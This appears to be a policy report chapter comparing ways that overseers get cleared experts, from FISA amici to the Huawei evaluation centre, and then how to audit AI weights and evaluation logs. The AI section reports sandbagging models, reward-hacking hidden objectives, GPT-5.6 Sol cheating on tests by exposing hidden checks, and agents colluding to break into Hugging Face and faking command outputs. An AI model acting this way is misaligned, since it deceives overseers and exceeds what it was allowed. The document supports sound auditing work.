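An overseer's good judgement is not enough when the briefer is the party under review. Rockefeller's briefers may have been entirely honest, but he had no way to tell, and they decided what to leave out. Officials who believe in a programme can mislead a senator without saying anything false, for example by describing its safeguards at length and its failures in one sentence. She may have the judgement to be suspicious, but she still won't know what they left out.

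Judging a briefer's credibility also fails when the briefer is honest but mistaken. Judges and legislators learn to spot evasion, contradiction and nerves, but a witness who sincerely believes a false report shows none of these. If Alexander's account is accurate, some of the people who assured the court about the alert list believed what they said, so more honesty would not have helped.

An overseer can still expose some mistakes of this kind by asking good general questions, such as how a briefer knows what he is telling her and whether he has checked it himself. If Howard had asked the NSA's witness those questions in August 2006, a full answer would have been that a lawyer had written the description and his colleagues had not objected.

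## Ways of giving overseers cleared experts

A judge in Howard's position can ask witnesses how they know something, but he needs someone else to check their answers. Apart from permanent engineering staffs like the nuclear safety board's, American and British overseers have tried at least five ways of getting an expert to do this. They differ in who chooses, clears and pays the expert, what she may see, and whom she may report to.

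### Trustworthiness and independence

Vetting tests whether an expert will keep the secrets she learns, not whether she is independent of the body under review. She is independent if she can report an unwelcome finding about that body without losing anything it controls.

An adjudicator who asks the physicist studying the missile interceptor about her outside work wants to know whether an employer might get secrets out of her, not whether she might go easy on the agency that runs the programme. She could be trustworthy and still earn a third of her income from that agency, or have no contract with it now but hope for one next year. Even if the committee pays her and she never wants to work for the agency, she may need its permission to read the next annex, and a harsh report on this year's tests could delay that permission.

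Overseers often have to trade off an expert's independence against their ability to pass vetting. A retired professor who has criticised interceptors for decades may be independent, yet fail the vetting because of debts or relatives abroad. In a narrow field, nearly everyone who understands the evidence has at some time taken money from someone who produces it, so an overseer may have to accept some dependence and make sure that the body under review can't exploit it.

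### The Senate's Technical Advisory Group

In 1997 the Senate Intelligence Committee recruited a Technical Advisory Group, which it described as an independent panel of 22 people from the private sector, each selected for expertise in a particular discipline. The committee's own audit staff at the time consisted of three people. Many of the group's members had never worked in intelligence. In a later report, the committee wrote that members came from both government and industry and that many had extensive intelligence experience, so the membership may have changed. Members were unpaid, and their fields included computing, telecommunications, satellites, physics and chemical engineering.

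The group's 1998 study of the NSA covered the agency's current and planned operations and its research programmes. The members concluded that the NSA had put off modernising its equipment so that it could meet daily demands for intelligence, and now lacked the technology and staff even to keep up its existing work. They recommended new business practices and more money. The committee made rebuilding the NSA its top priority and moved funds towards that work in two successive budgets. When the group reviewed the agency again in spring 2000, it was more hopeful, because the NSA's director had begun a modernisation programme the previous November.

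In 1998 the group also found that the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, had fallen behind in technical knowledge and training. Two years later the committee asked the group to go back and assess what had changed. This let the group check whether its advice had been taken, which few of an overseer's outside experts get to do.

In April 1999 the group briefed senators on spy satellites. Generals, field commanders and policymakers all wanted different pictures, and the group found that the agencies had not analysed these competing demands rigorously enough. It suggested that smaller systems for particular users might be cheaper than large ones meant for everyone. It also warned that the agencies were planning to collect far more imagery than they could process. The programmes under review included the Future Imagery Architecture, a new generation of satellites.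 The group's advice did not prevent years of delay and billions of dollars in overruns, and the government cancelled the optical part of that programme in 2005.

Because the committee chose the members, the agencies could not pick friendly reviewers. But a volunteer such as a satellite engineer may work for a company that sells to the agencies he is reviewing. The group recommended more money for both the NSA and the CIA. It also argued for aggressively developing "measurement and signature intelligence", which identifies targets by physical traces such as heat or chemical residue, and the committee increased the funding for that too. These recommendations may all have been right, and there is no sign that anyone slanted a finding, but members from industry would have had little reason to oppose them.

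The agencies also had a reason to cooperate, because they benefit when a group tells senators that an agency is short of money. The group's success is therefore weak evidence of how the agencies would have treated the same volunteers if the committee had sent them to check whether a wiretapping programme was legal.

### Friends of the surveillance court

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court got outside advisers, each called an amicus curiae (friend of the court), in June 2015, six years after Walton's order. By law, the court must keep a list of at least five and may choose them for legal or technical expertise. The Intercept (2015) reported that its first choice was Preston Burton, a criminal defence lawyer known for representing accused spies. The judges have since chosen at least one technologist, Ben Johnson, a software entrepreneur who once worked for the NSA.

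The court made seven appointments in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*. They went to five people, at least three of whom (Amy Jeffress, David Kris and Marc Zwillinger) are lawyers. The office counts each person's appointments separately, even if two people advise on the same case, so the seven appointments covered at most seven cases. The government submitted 352 applications that year.

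This is less alarming than it looks, because most applications concern one target and the judges don't simply approve them. In 2024 they modified 69 of the 352 applications and refused part of another 15, about 24 per cent in total, and they must have done most of this without an amicus. But judges who narrow an order rely on the government's description of the surveillance, as did the judges who approved the NSA's alert list.

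The original rule on appointments would probably not have helped the judges who received the NSA's false description of the alert list. A judge must appoint an amicus when he thinks an application presents a "novel or significant" interpretation of the law, unless he finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The false description made each renewal look routine, so it would have hidden the reason to appoint an expert, although a judge could still have chosen to.

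Congress partly fixed this in April 2024. When the government asks the court to approve its yearly certifications under section 702, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, the judges must now appoint an amicus unless they find that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. They made no such finding in 2024. The rule applies even if no one has noticed a problem, but it wouldn't have covered the telephone records, which the NSA collected under a different section.

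The new duty may not last. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continues because the court had already authorised it until March 2027. If Congress doesn't renew the law, an amicus will have no further certifications to examine.

An amicus may see the application and other material that the court considers relevant. He can read classified papers only if he has a clearance and the access is consistent with national security. The court can pay him. These terms give the judges more control than a congressional committee has over its experts. But an amicus normally works from papers, and in August 2006 he would have received the same false description as the judge. An engineer might well have asked to see how the alert process worked, though the judge would have had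 to order a demonstration.

Some politicians have also objected to the judges' freedom to choose. When the judges appointed Jennifer Daskal, a lawyer who had ties to the Biden administration's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee called the appointment ridiculous. Fox News' *GOP rips FISA court for tapping ex-Biden ‘disinformation’ lawyer* describes a bill by Senator Grassley that would give Congress a say in the choice. Members of Congress could use that say to insist on more engineers, but the dispute over Daskal suggests they would argue about politics instead.

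### The privacy board's technologists

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. Its technologists are permanent staff, so they can follow a programme for years. They work for the board, not for the agencies it reviews. The law entitles the board to agency records, including classified ones.

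The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has far more lawyers than technology specialists on its staff. Each of its five members has a lawyer as a personal counsellor, and other lawyers advise the board as a whole. The board's *Board Staff* page mentions technology specialists in general but names only one, Geoff Cohen. He has a doctorate in computer science and more than 15 years' experience of leading technical investigations of software, some of them as an expert witness. This experience suits the job well, but one person would struggle to keep up with the technical work of several intelligence agencies.

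Until January 2025, the board also had a technologist member, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. President Trump then fired him and the other two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Sharon Bradford Franklin. Felten and LeBlanc sued, and Walton, the judge who had exposed the alert list, declared their dismissals void in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later, three appeal judges suspended his ruling in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

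The appeals court then put the case on hold in October 2025 until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 17 November that the two men's lawyer had told a D.C. Circuit panel that Congress meant the board to be independent of the president. The panel has not ruled.

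The board needs three members for a quorum and has only one, Beth Williams, a Justice Department official in Trump's first term. Without a quorum it can't open or close projects, though staff can continue work the members have already approved, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign*. Cohen may therefore keep his job as a technologist with nobody able to assign him a new programme to examine.

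In April 2026 the board nevertheless published a report supporting the section 702 powers. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to fall for it. A spokesperson replied that the board was issuing "professional staff reports" under rules it adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

The staff might have written the same report for a full board. But in 2023, when the board had five members, it split three to two over whether the FBI should need a court's approval to search section 702 data for Americans' messages. Williams was in the minority, and Trump has since fired all three members of that majority. The staff's technical work may be as good as before, but no member is left who might publish a dissent.

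### Britain's Technology Advisory Panel

Britain set up a permanent panel of scientists under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The panel was the only recommendation in a report by David Anderson, a barrister the government had asked to review the agencies' bulk collection of data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, appoints the panel's members. Its first chair was Bernard Silverman, a statistician and former chief scientific adviser at the Home Office.

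The panel advises the commissioner and ministers on how changing technology affects surveillance powers and how agencies could use those powers with less intrusion on privacy. Members can require officials to give them the documents and information they need for this work. The panel must answer the commissioner's questions, but it may also raise subjects on its own initiative, which would have helped Daschle, who said he didn't know what to ask.

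The panel reports to the commissioner every year, with a copy to the home secretary. The home secretary signs many of the warrants that the commissioner's office reviews, and the Home Office provides the commissioner's money and staff, so the department has some hold over the body that checks it. The danger seems smaller than it would be if the Home Office chose the panel's members.

The panel's effect is hard to judge because most of its advice is secret and concerns general questions, not individual warrants. It did not uncover the most serious failure of its early years. MI5, the domestic security service, had for years held intercepted data in a computer system without proper controls on copying and deleting it. The commissioner learned of this from MI5 in early 2019, about a year after the panel began work. A part-time panel with a broad remit could easily miss such a problem unless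 someone sent it to inspect the system.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

The most thorough of the five arrangements put engineers inside the company they were examining. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to know whether the Huawei equipment in British networks was safe. The engineers examined the source code, which is software in the form programmers write it. They needed Huawei's permission because the code was a trade secret, and security clearances because the government's knowledge of threats to the networks was classified.

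Huawei owned the centre and paid everyone in it. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to supply the staff or at least supervise them more closely. A review by the prime minister's national security adviser left the engineers on Huawei's payroll, partly because the company's own employees could get code and explanations from its designers more easily. The review separated the salary from most of the powers that usually come with it:

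- GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff.
- The government vetted the engineers, and Huawei had no part in the decision.
- GCHQ's cyber security arm, which became the National Cyber Security Centre, guided what the engineers examined, and they could take a security concern straight to it.
- Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered.
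- From 2014 an oversight board with a GCHQ official in the chair supervised the centre and published an annual report. Huawei had seats on the board but did not control it.

The centre had about 40 staff by the end of the 2010s. They needed Developed Vetting, the highest standard level of British clearance. This generally took about six months, and new recruits could work under escort while they waited. Recruitment was difficult because the centre needed people who could take telecommunications software apart and pass the vetting, and other employers wanted the same people. Working under escort makes sensible use of the wait, but it also takes up a cleared colleague's time.

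In its first three reports the oversight board concluded that the centre had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. But in July 2018 it said it could offer only limited assurance, because of weaknesses in how Huawei wrote and managed its software. The report of March 2019 was harsher. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, the engineers had found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. Hundreds of partial copies were scattered through the rest of the code. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

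The National Cyber Security Centre attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Politicians mostly wanted to know whether Huawei had hidden a back door for Beijing, but the engineers had found careless mistakes that an attacker from any country could use.

For years the engineers also could not confirm that the source code Huawei gave them matched the software running in British networks. To check, they would have to build the code into a working program and compare the two programs. Huawei's build process was so untidy that they would not match even if nobody had tampered with either. The engineers could find faults in the code, but they could not use it to prove that the equipment in British networks was safe.

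The harsh reports are the best evidence that the safeguards worked, since people paid by Huawei supplied findings that its opponents quoted around the world. The three favourable reports cast some doubt on this, because some of the bad practices found later had existed for years, though the engineers may have needed that long to get through the code. The safeguards also protected the engineers much better from Huawei than from the government, whose cyber security officials supervised the centre and had advised that the risk from Huawei was manageable.

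In July 2020 ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after the end of that year, and told them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions rather than Huawei's code. The sanctions had restricted Huawei's supply of computer chips, and British officials doubted that they could assess the security of whatever it used instead.

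### What an expert can say afterwards

An expert must keep what she learns secret even after her access ends, which may be after a month. American officials and consultants who read compartmented intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit any later writing that touches on it for pre-publication review, in which government officials remove whatever they consider classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim the book contained anything classified.

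Such review makes sense because the physicist may not realise that a harmless-looking figure for a sensor's range would help an enemy evade the sensor. But officials at the agency she has criticised may be reading her draft, and they can delay its publication without banning it. Five former officials sued over delays and vague standards, but a federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021.

For a researcher whose career depends on publishing, a few months' delay may let someone else publish first. She may also struggle to prove that an idea in a later paper came from her own work rather than a secret file. If an official misdescribes her findings in public, she can't use classified details to correct him, and people may take her silence for agreement. Some good candidates probably decline to sign for these reasons. A company's nondisclosure contract can have similar effects if it lets the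 company decide what counts as confidential, because the company could cite commercial sensitivity to hide an embarrassing failed test.

A cleared expert can still speak in private. US government nondisclosure agreements must preserve the signer's right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. This protects her if she finds a crime, but it is less clearly useful if she merely thinks the agency's tests were too easy.

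An expert who reports to only one body depends on that body to share the expert's findings with anyone else. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to how search filters let analysts reach Americans' communications. The government had until 13 September to publish the court's opinion or a summary, but had published neither by 27 October, IBTimes UK reported. Any amicus who had advised the court on the filters could not explain the problem to the public while Congress debated whether to renew the surveillance law.

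The Huawei board handled this better than most by publishing the number of OpenSSL copies and its overall level of confidence while withholding details that would have helped someone attack a network. An American committee could set similar terms for an expert before she starts, because it would be much harder to get the agency to accept them after she had found something embarrassing. The terms would let her publish her conclusion, how confident she is, and whether she saw enough to be sure, and would require the agency to raise any objection within a fixed time.

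### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who clears | Who pays | What experts may see | To whom they report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical Advisory Group | Senate intelligence committee | Executive branch | Nobody (volunteers) | Programmes the committee asks about | The committee |
| Surveillance court amici | The judges | Executive branch | The court | Papers the court considers relevant | The judges |
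| Privacy board technologists | The board | Executive branch | The board | Records of counterterrorism programmes | The board, which reports to the president and Congress |
| Technology Advisory Panel | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | British government | The commissioner's budget | Documents and information members require | The commissioner and ministers |
| Huawei centre | Huawei, with GCHQ leading on senior posts | British government | Huawei | Source code and equipment | Huawei, network operators, the National Cyber Security Centre and the oversight board |

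The most common weakness, shown in the column on clearance, is that the government under review decides who can be cleared. An American committee or court can choose any expert, but the executive branch, whose programme she will examine, decides whether she is eligible. Britain has the same problem when the panel reviews its intelligence agencies. The Huawei centre avoided it because the government vetted the engineers, but the review was of a company. Its design should therefore suit overseeing companies better than overseeing governments, unless the government also wants the company to do well.

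Most of the experts also depended on someone else to give them work. The advisory group studied what senators asked about, an amicus waits for a judge to request help, and the privacy board can't start a project without a quorum. The British panel may choose its own subjects, but it has too few people and too little time to inspect many systems. A pool of experts cleared in advance by an agency would have the same problem if nobody had the job of calling on it.

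Few of these experts could test anything themselves. An amicus can point out that a description makes no sense, whereas the engineers in Banbury could open the software and count the copies. But they could not make Huawei fix it. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but in March 2019 the oversight board found no material progress on the problems it had reported the previous summer.

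## What it takes to interpret model weights and evaluation logs

The engineers in Banbury could count the copies of OpenSSL because programmers write source code for other people to read. But a computer sets model weights during training, and even the people who ran the training can't read them. Evaluation logs are mostly in English, but someone can follow every sentence and still not know whether the test was any good.

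### Two terabytes of numbers

A model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills 2.1 terabytes if each number takes two bytes. Someone who read one number a second without stopping would need about 33,000 years and would learn nothing about the model, because no single number stands for a fact or an intention. The numbers produce something meaningful only when a computer combines them in the right order to turn a prompt into a reply.

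To make that happen, a reviewer needs software that matches the model's design and enough specialised chips to hold the file. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, she needs at least 27 of them, linked together. A committee that wins a copy of the weights has therefore won little unless it also has the machines and engineers to run them. It may do better to ask for time on the company's own machines, but then it has to trust the company about which model is running. (The Banbury engineers had a similar problem matching Huawei's code to its equipment. Two identical files of weights are easy to match, if the company lets someone check the one in service.)

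With the weights and the machines, an expert can investigate the model in several ways:

- She can run it on questions and tasks, and see what it does in the conditions she tries. She can also write the first words of its answer for it, or have it continue a raw text, which a public chat window doesn't normally allow.
- She can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of her own. If its score jumps after one or two examples, it may have had the ability all along.
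- She can examine its internals by recording the numbers it computes while it answers, and look for patterns that go with, say, deception.

None of this can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden aim. The expert can only report that she looked in certain ways and didn't find one, so the value of her report depends on how often such searches find one that exists.

### Searching a model for something hidden

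In 2025 Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to have a hidden objective: to give answers it had learned would score highly with the automated graders used in training. Four teams then tried to find the objective without being told what it was. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

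This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the result doesn't show which of the two an overseer should seek first. The teams also weren't tested on any models without a problem, so the result doesn't show how often they would report one that wasn't there.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed honest models with sandbagging ones, which conceal what they can do. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One group trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were honest, but the group gave two of them odd habits, overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead anyone searching for sandbagging. A second group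 of three or four people, who had the weights, had to identify the sandbagging models.

In the first round, the reviewers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internals, but could not fine-tune the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that Cedar, which was a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. Cedar had been trained to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. A tool that looked for signs of deception in the models' internals gave evidence against one sandbagger, but it also raised false alarms about honest models, and the reviewers didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

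In the second round they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to fine-tune any model on the hacking test, the only test the other sandbagger was failing on purpose, and they became less suspicious of that model. They finished with two right out of five.

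The 240 hours come to six working weeks for one person, so a small team could fit a search like this into a 30-day government review, but it could still get most of the answers wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to sandbag, which may make them harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. But fine-tuning may work less well on a model that learned by accident than it did on theirs. One team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are also too few to give a general success rate.

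*AuditBench* (2026) has a larger sample because Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of people. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as raw text, raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than this tool, and one cut the rate to 22.3 per cent.

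This investigator was a small model that often misread or underused the internal tools' output, so a human expert might get more from those tools. Even so, an overseer with limited bargaining power should probably ask first for unrestricted ways to prompt the model under investigation and for permission to fine-tune it.

### Checking an evaluation log

Most overseers will see logs long before they see weights. Many logs record the work of an agent, an AI model that carries out a task in steps using software tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a log into what the agent received, what it did and what it handed in. What the agent received can be hard to reconstruct, because its instructions come from the test's designers, the software around the model and the company that supplies the model.

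A reviewer needs to know which version of the model was tested, since a version without safety filters may attempt things that the public version refuses. She also needs to know which tools the model had and whether they worked. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failures.

A low score may also mean that the testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities. Agents on hacking tasks keep improving as testers let them process more text, so a low limit can make a capable model look weak. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) examines a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores. The logs showed that the agent had sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. An official who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model couldn't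 hack.

An error in the scoring rule can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A fault in scoring one set of tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16 per cent less capable. Missing runs can distort the results as much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeds in 30, fails in 30 and runs out of time in 40. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the testers count the unfinished attempts and 50 per cent if they drop them. The testers can have good reasons to drop runs, such as a computer crash, but a reviewer can't judge those reasons unless she knows the runs existed.

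Cheating usually raises an agent's score. Agents have found the answers to hacking puzzles on blogs and copied the solution to a programming task from the later history of the same project. Sometimes the testers give the answers away. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that the official agent supplied with one customer-service test had examples from the test in its instructions. They discovered this only when they analysed the logs after testing the agent.

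The model may also have recognised that it was taking a test. In one safety test, error messages revealed a folder called "benchmark". A reviewer can search the model's reasoning for such clues and for words like "scenario" or "evaluation". The word "test" alone is a poor guide because programmers test software all the time. Finding these words doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. In one log, though, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would count against it. A model may not write down its reasons, so a log without such remarks is only mildly reassuring.

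### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, the result of one test depended almost entirely on how cheating was scored. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, was measuring the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test had over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

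Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret checks on its answer, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
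| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies outside the test's reliable range |

Each rule has some merit. Sol broke the terms of the task, so it didn't do what the task was meant to measure, and a customer who wanted honest work would call that a failure. But an overseer worried about hacking might see the extraction of hidden code as an alarming success. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these views, but it left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

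METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but the other scores came from OpenAI, and nobody could have reached the conclusion from the 11.3-hour figure alone. If a legislator's briefing paper gave only that figure, and an aide looked it up and confirmed it, the legislator still wouldn't know how little it showed about Sol's abilities.

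OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the evaluation before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model's logs showed much less cheating, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide it. An outside reviewer who sees only the results of pre-release tests cannot tell whether the model is cheating less or hiding it.

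### What full transcripts add

The strongest case for reading transcripts in full comes from a test that many companies had used to compare their models, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service assistant. Kirgis and colleagues had AI models read the logs of 13 agents, then checked each suspicious task by hand and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the official answer broke the airline policy that the agent had to follow, and in others the instructions were ambiguous or the database was wrong.

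The researchers measured how often an agent could do the same task five times without failing. The average was 20.8 per cent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 per cent on the 25 sound ones. The faulty tasks must therefore have averaged 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6 per cent, so almost no agent could pass them reliably. Another group independently found many of the same faults. That and the hand checks make it less likely that the researchers simply threw out the hard questions, which was a risk because they began by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed.

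The logs also showed differences that would matter to an airline choosing between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to grant a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade when a simulated customer kept pushing.

Testers should fix the faulty tasks, but they will still need to read logs. They found these faults that way, and a more capable agent will find shortcuts that the designers of a better test didn't foresee. The practical difficulty for overseers is getting access to the logs, because companies worry about exposing trade secrets and about test questions leaking into future training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Those evaluators would face the same limits as an uncleared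 specialist reading a sanitised log.

### Three people and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found ways to message one another and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review of the agents' logs is the fullest public account of outsiders trying to interpret such evidence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

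At a minute each, 70,000 messages would take one reader about 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks. Even reading for 12 hours a day, the three reviewers could have read fewer than a fifth of them. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, and one of five million tokens would take a person roughly 250 hours to read. OpenAI let the reviewers' AI tools process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to process 1,300 transcripts of that length in about 16 minutes.

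METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The reviewers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions for the review to answer, such as what the agents had done and in what order, and whether they had tried to conceal it. The review did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

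OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the reviewers had to paraphrase others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its findings.

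The reviewers nearly published findings based on a minority of the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers found the senders of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the reviewers back to see a much fuller set.

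With the fuller set they could trace 99 messages out of 100 to an agent, and they judged that it covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. They also found, as they had not from the first set, that the agents had faked the output of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The faked passages they found were small trials and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. So a reviewer who assumes that a log records what happened can be wrong even if the company hands over everything it has.

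The sampling check required no knowledge of hacking and little of machine learning, so a statistician, or an aide with some training, could have asked for it on the first day. Getting a fuller set still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and the review took four weeks, ending on 26 August. Before it started, The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months.

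### Who checks the AI reader

Most of the AI readers the three reviewers used were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself under investigation because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were Sol. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the reviewers could only spot-check. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent gave an innocent description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code, the AI reader didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

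A search for deception also missed the faked outputs. The reviewers found some of them only after adding a separate search for tampering, which missed others. They saw no case of Sol lying to them but couldn't rule it out. They believed a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but no such person could have read the material in six days.

An AI used to check another AI may itself be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the original task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read logs competently. This is plausible for well-defined questions, such as whether the agent refused, but less plausible for questions about what the agent intended.

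A better way to measure an AI reader's mistakes is to compare its verdicts with people's. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label a sample of logs without seeing the AI's verdicts, and that the sample include logs in which the AI found nothing. Suppose an AI reader flags 50 of 1,300 transcripts for cheating, and an expert confirms 45, or 90 per cent of them. If she then reads 100 of the other 1,250 and finds cheating in four, the AI probably missed about 50 cases. It would then have found fewer than half of the roughly 95 cases in total.

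AI models used to read this evidence can also be biased towards the work of similar models, so an overseer would benefit from using a second model from a different company. The first company may refuse to give a rival's model access to its secrets, and the second model would have to run on an approved system to read classified logs. The overseer may therefore need a gatekeeper to approve the software as well as the people who help with the review.

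### Which experts an overseer needs

Machine learning expertise is only part of what overseers need to interpret model weights and evaluation logs. A specialist who can fine-tune a model may not know whether its advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

| Task | Machine learning | Other expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the weights | Engineers who can set up large models on many chips | Computer security, to keep the weights from leaking |
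| Fine-tune the model or examine its internals | Researchers with practice in these methods | Statistics, to tell a real change from noise |
| Check the version, tools, settings and effort | Someone who has run similar tests | Knowledge of the subject, to say which tools a capable user would have |
| Judge a hacking log | Enough to follow how the agent works | Cyber security, to say whether the attack was real, new or one correction from working |
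| Judge answers about pathogens | Enough to know how the testers prompted the model | Biology with laboratory experience, to say what the answers would add to what a user could already find |
| Look for missing runs and judge the uncertainty | Little | Statistics and sampling |
| Check an AI reader | Skill in writing its instructions | Statistics, and people who know the subject to label the sample |

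A general aide can compare the number of runs in a report with the number in the log, ask who chose the transcripts, and ask what the score would be under a different scoring rule. She needs specialists to judge the answers.

Few people could do everything in the table, so an overseer will probably need a small team, whose members needn't all see the same evidence. The statistician can do much of her work from scores, dates and labels, without reading the text of an attack. The biologist has to read the dangerous answers but can usually do without the company's code. Dividing the evidence this way would make each person's need-to-know easier to justify, although someone on the team would still have to see enough of the whole to notice what none of the others had received.

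## Who now reviews AI evidence, and who can refuse them

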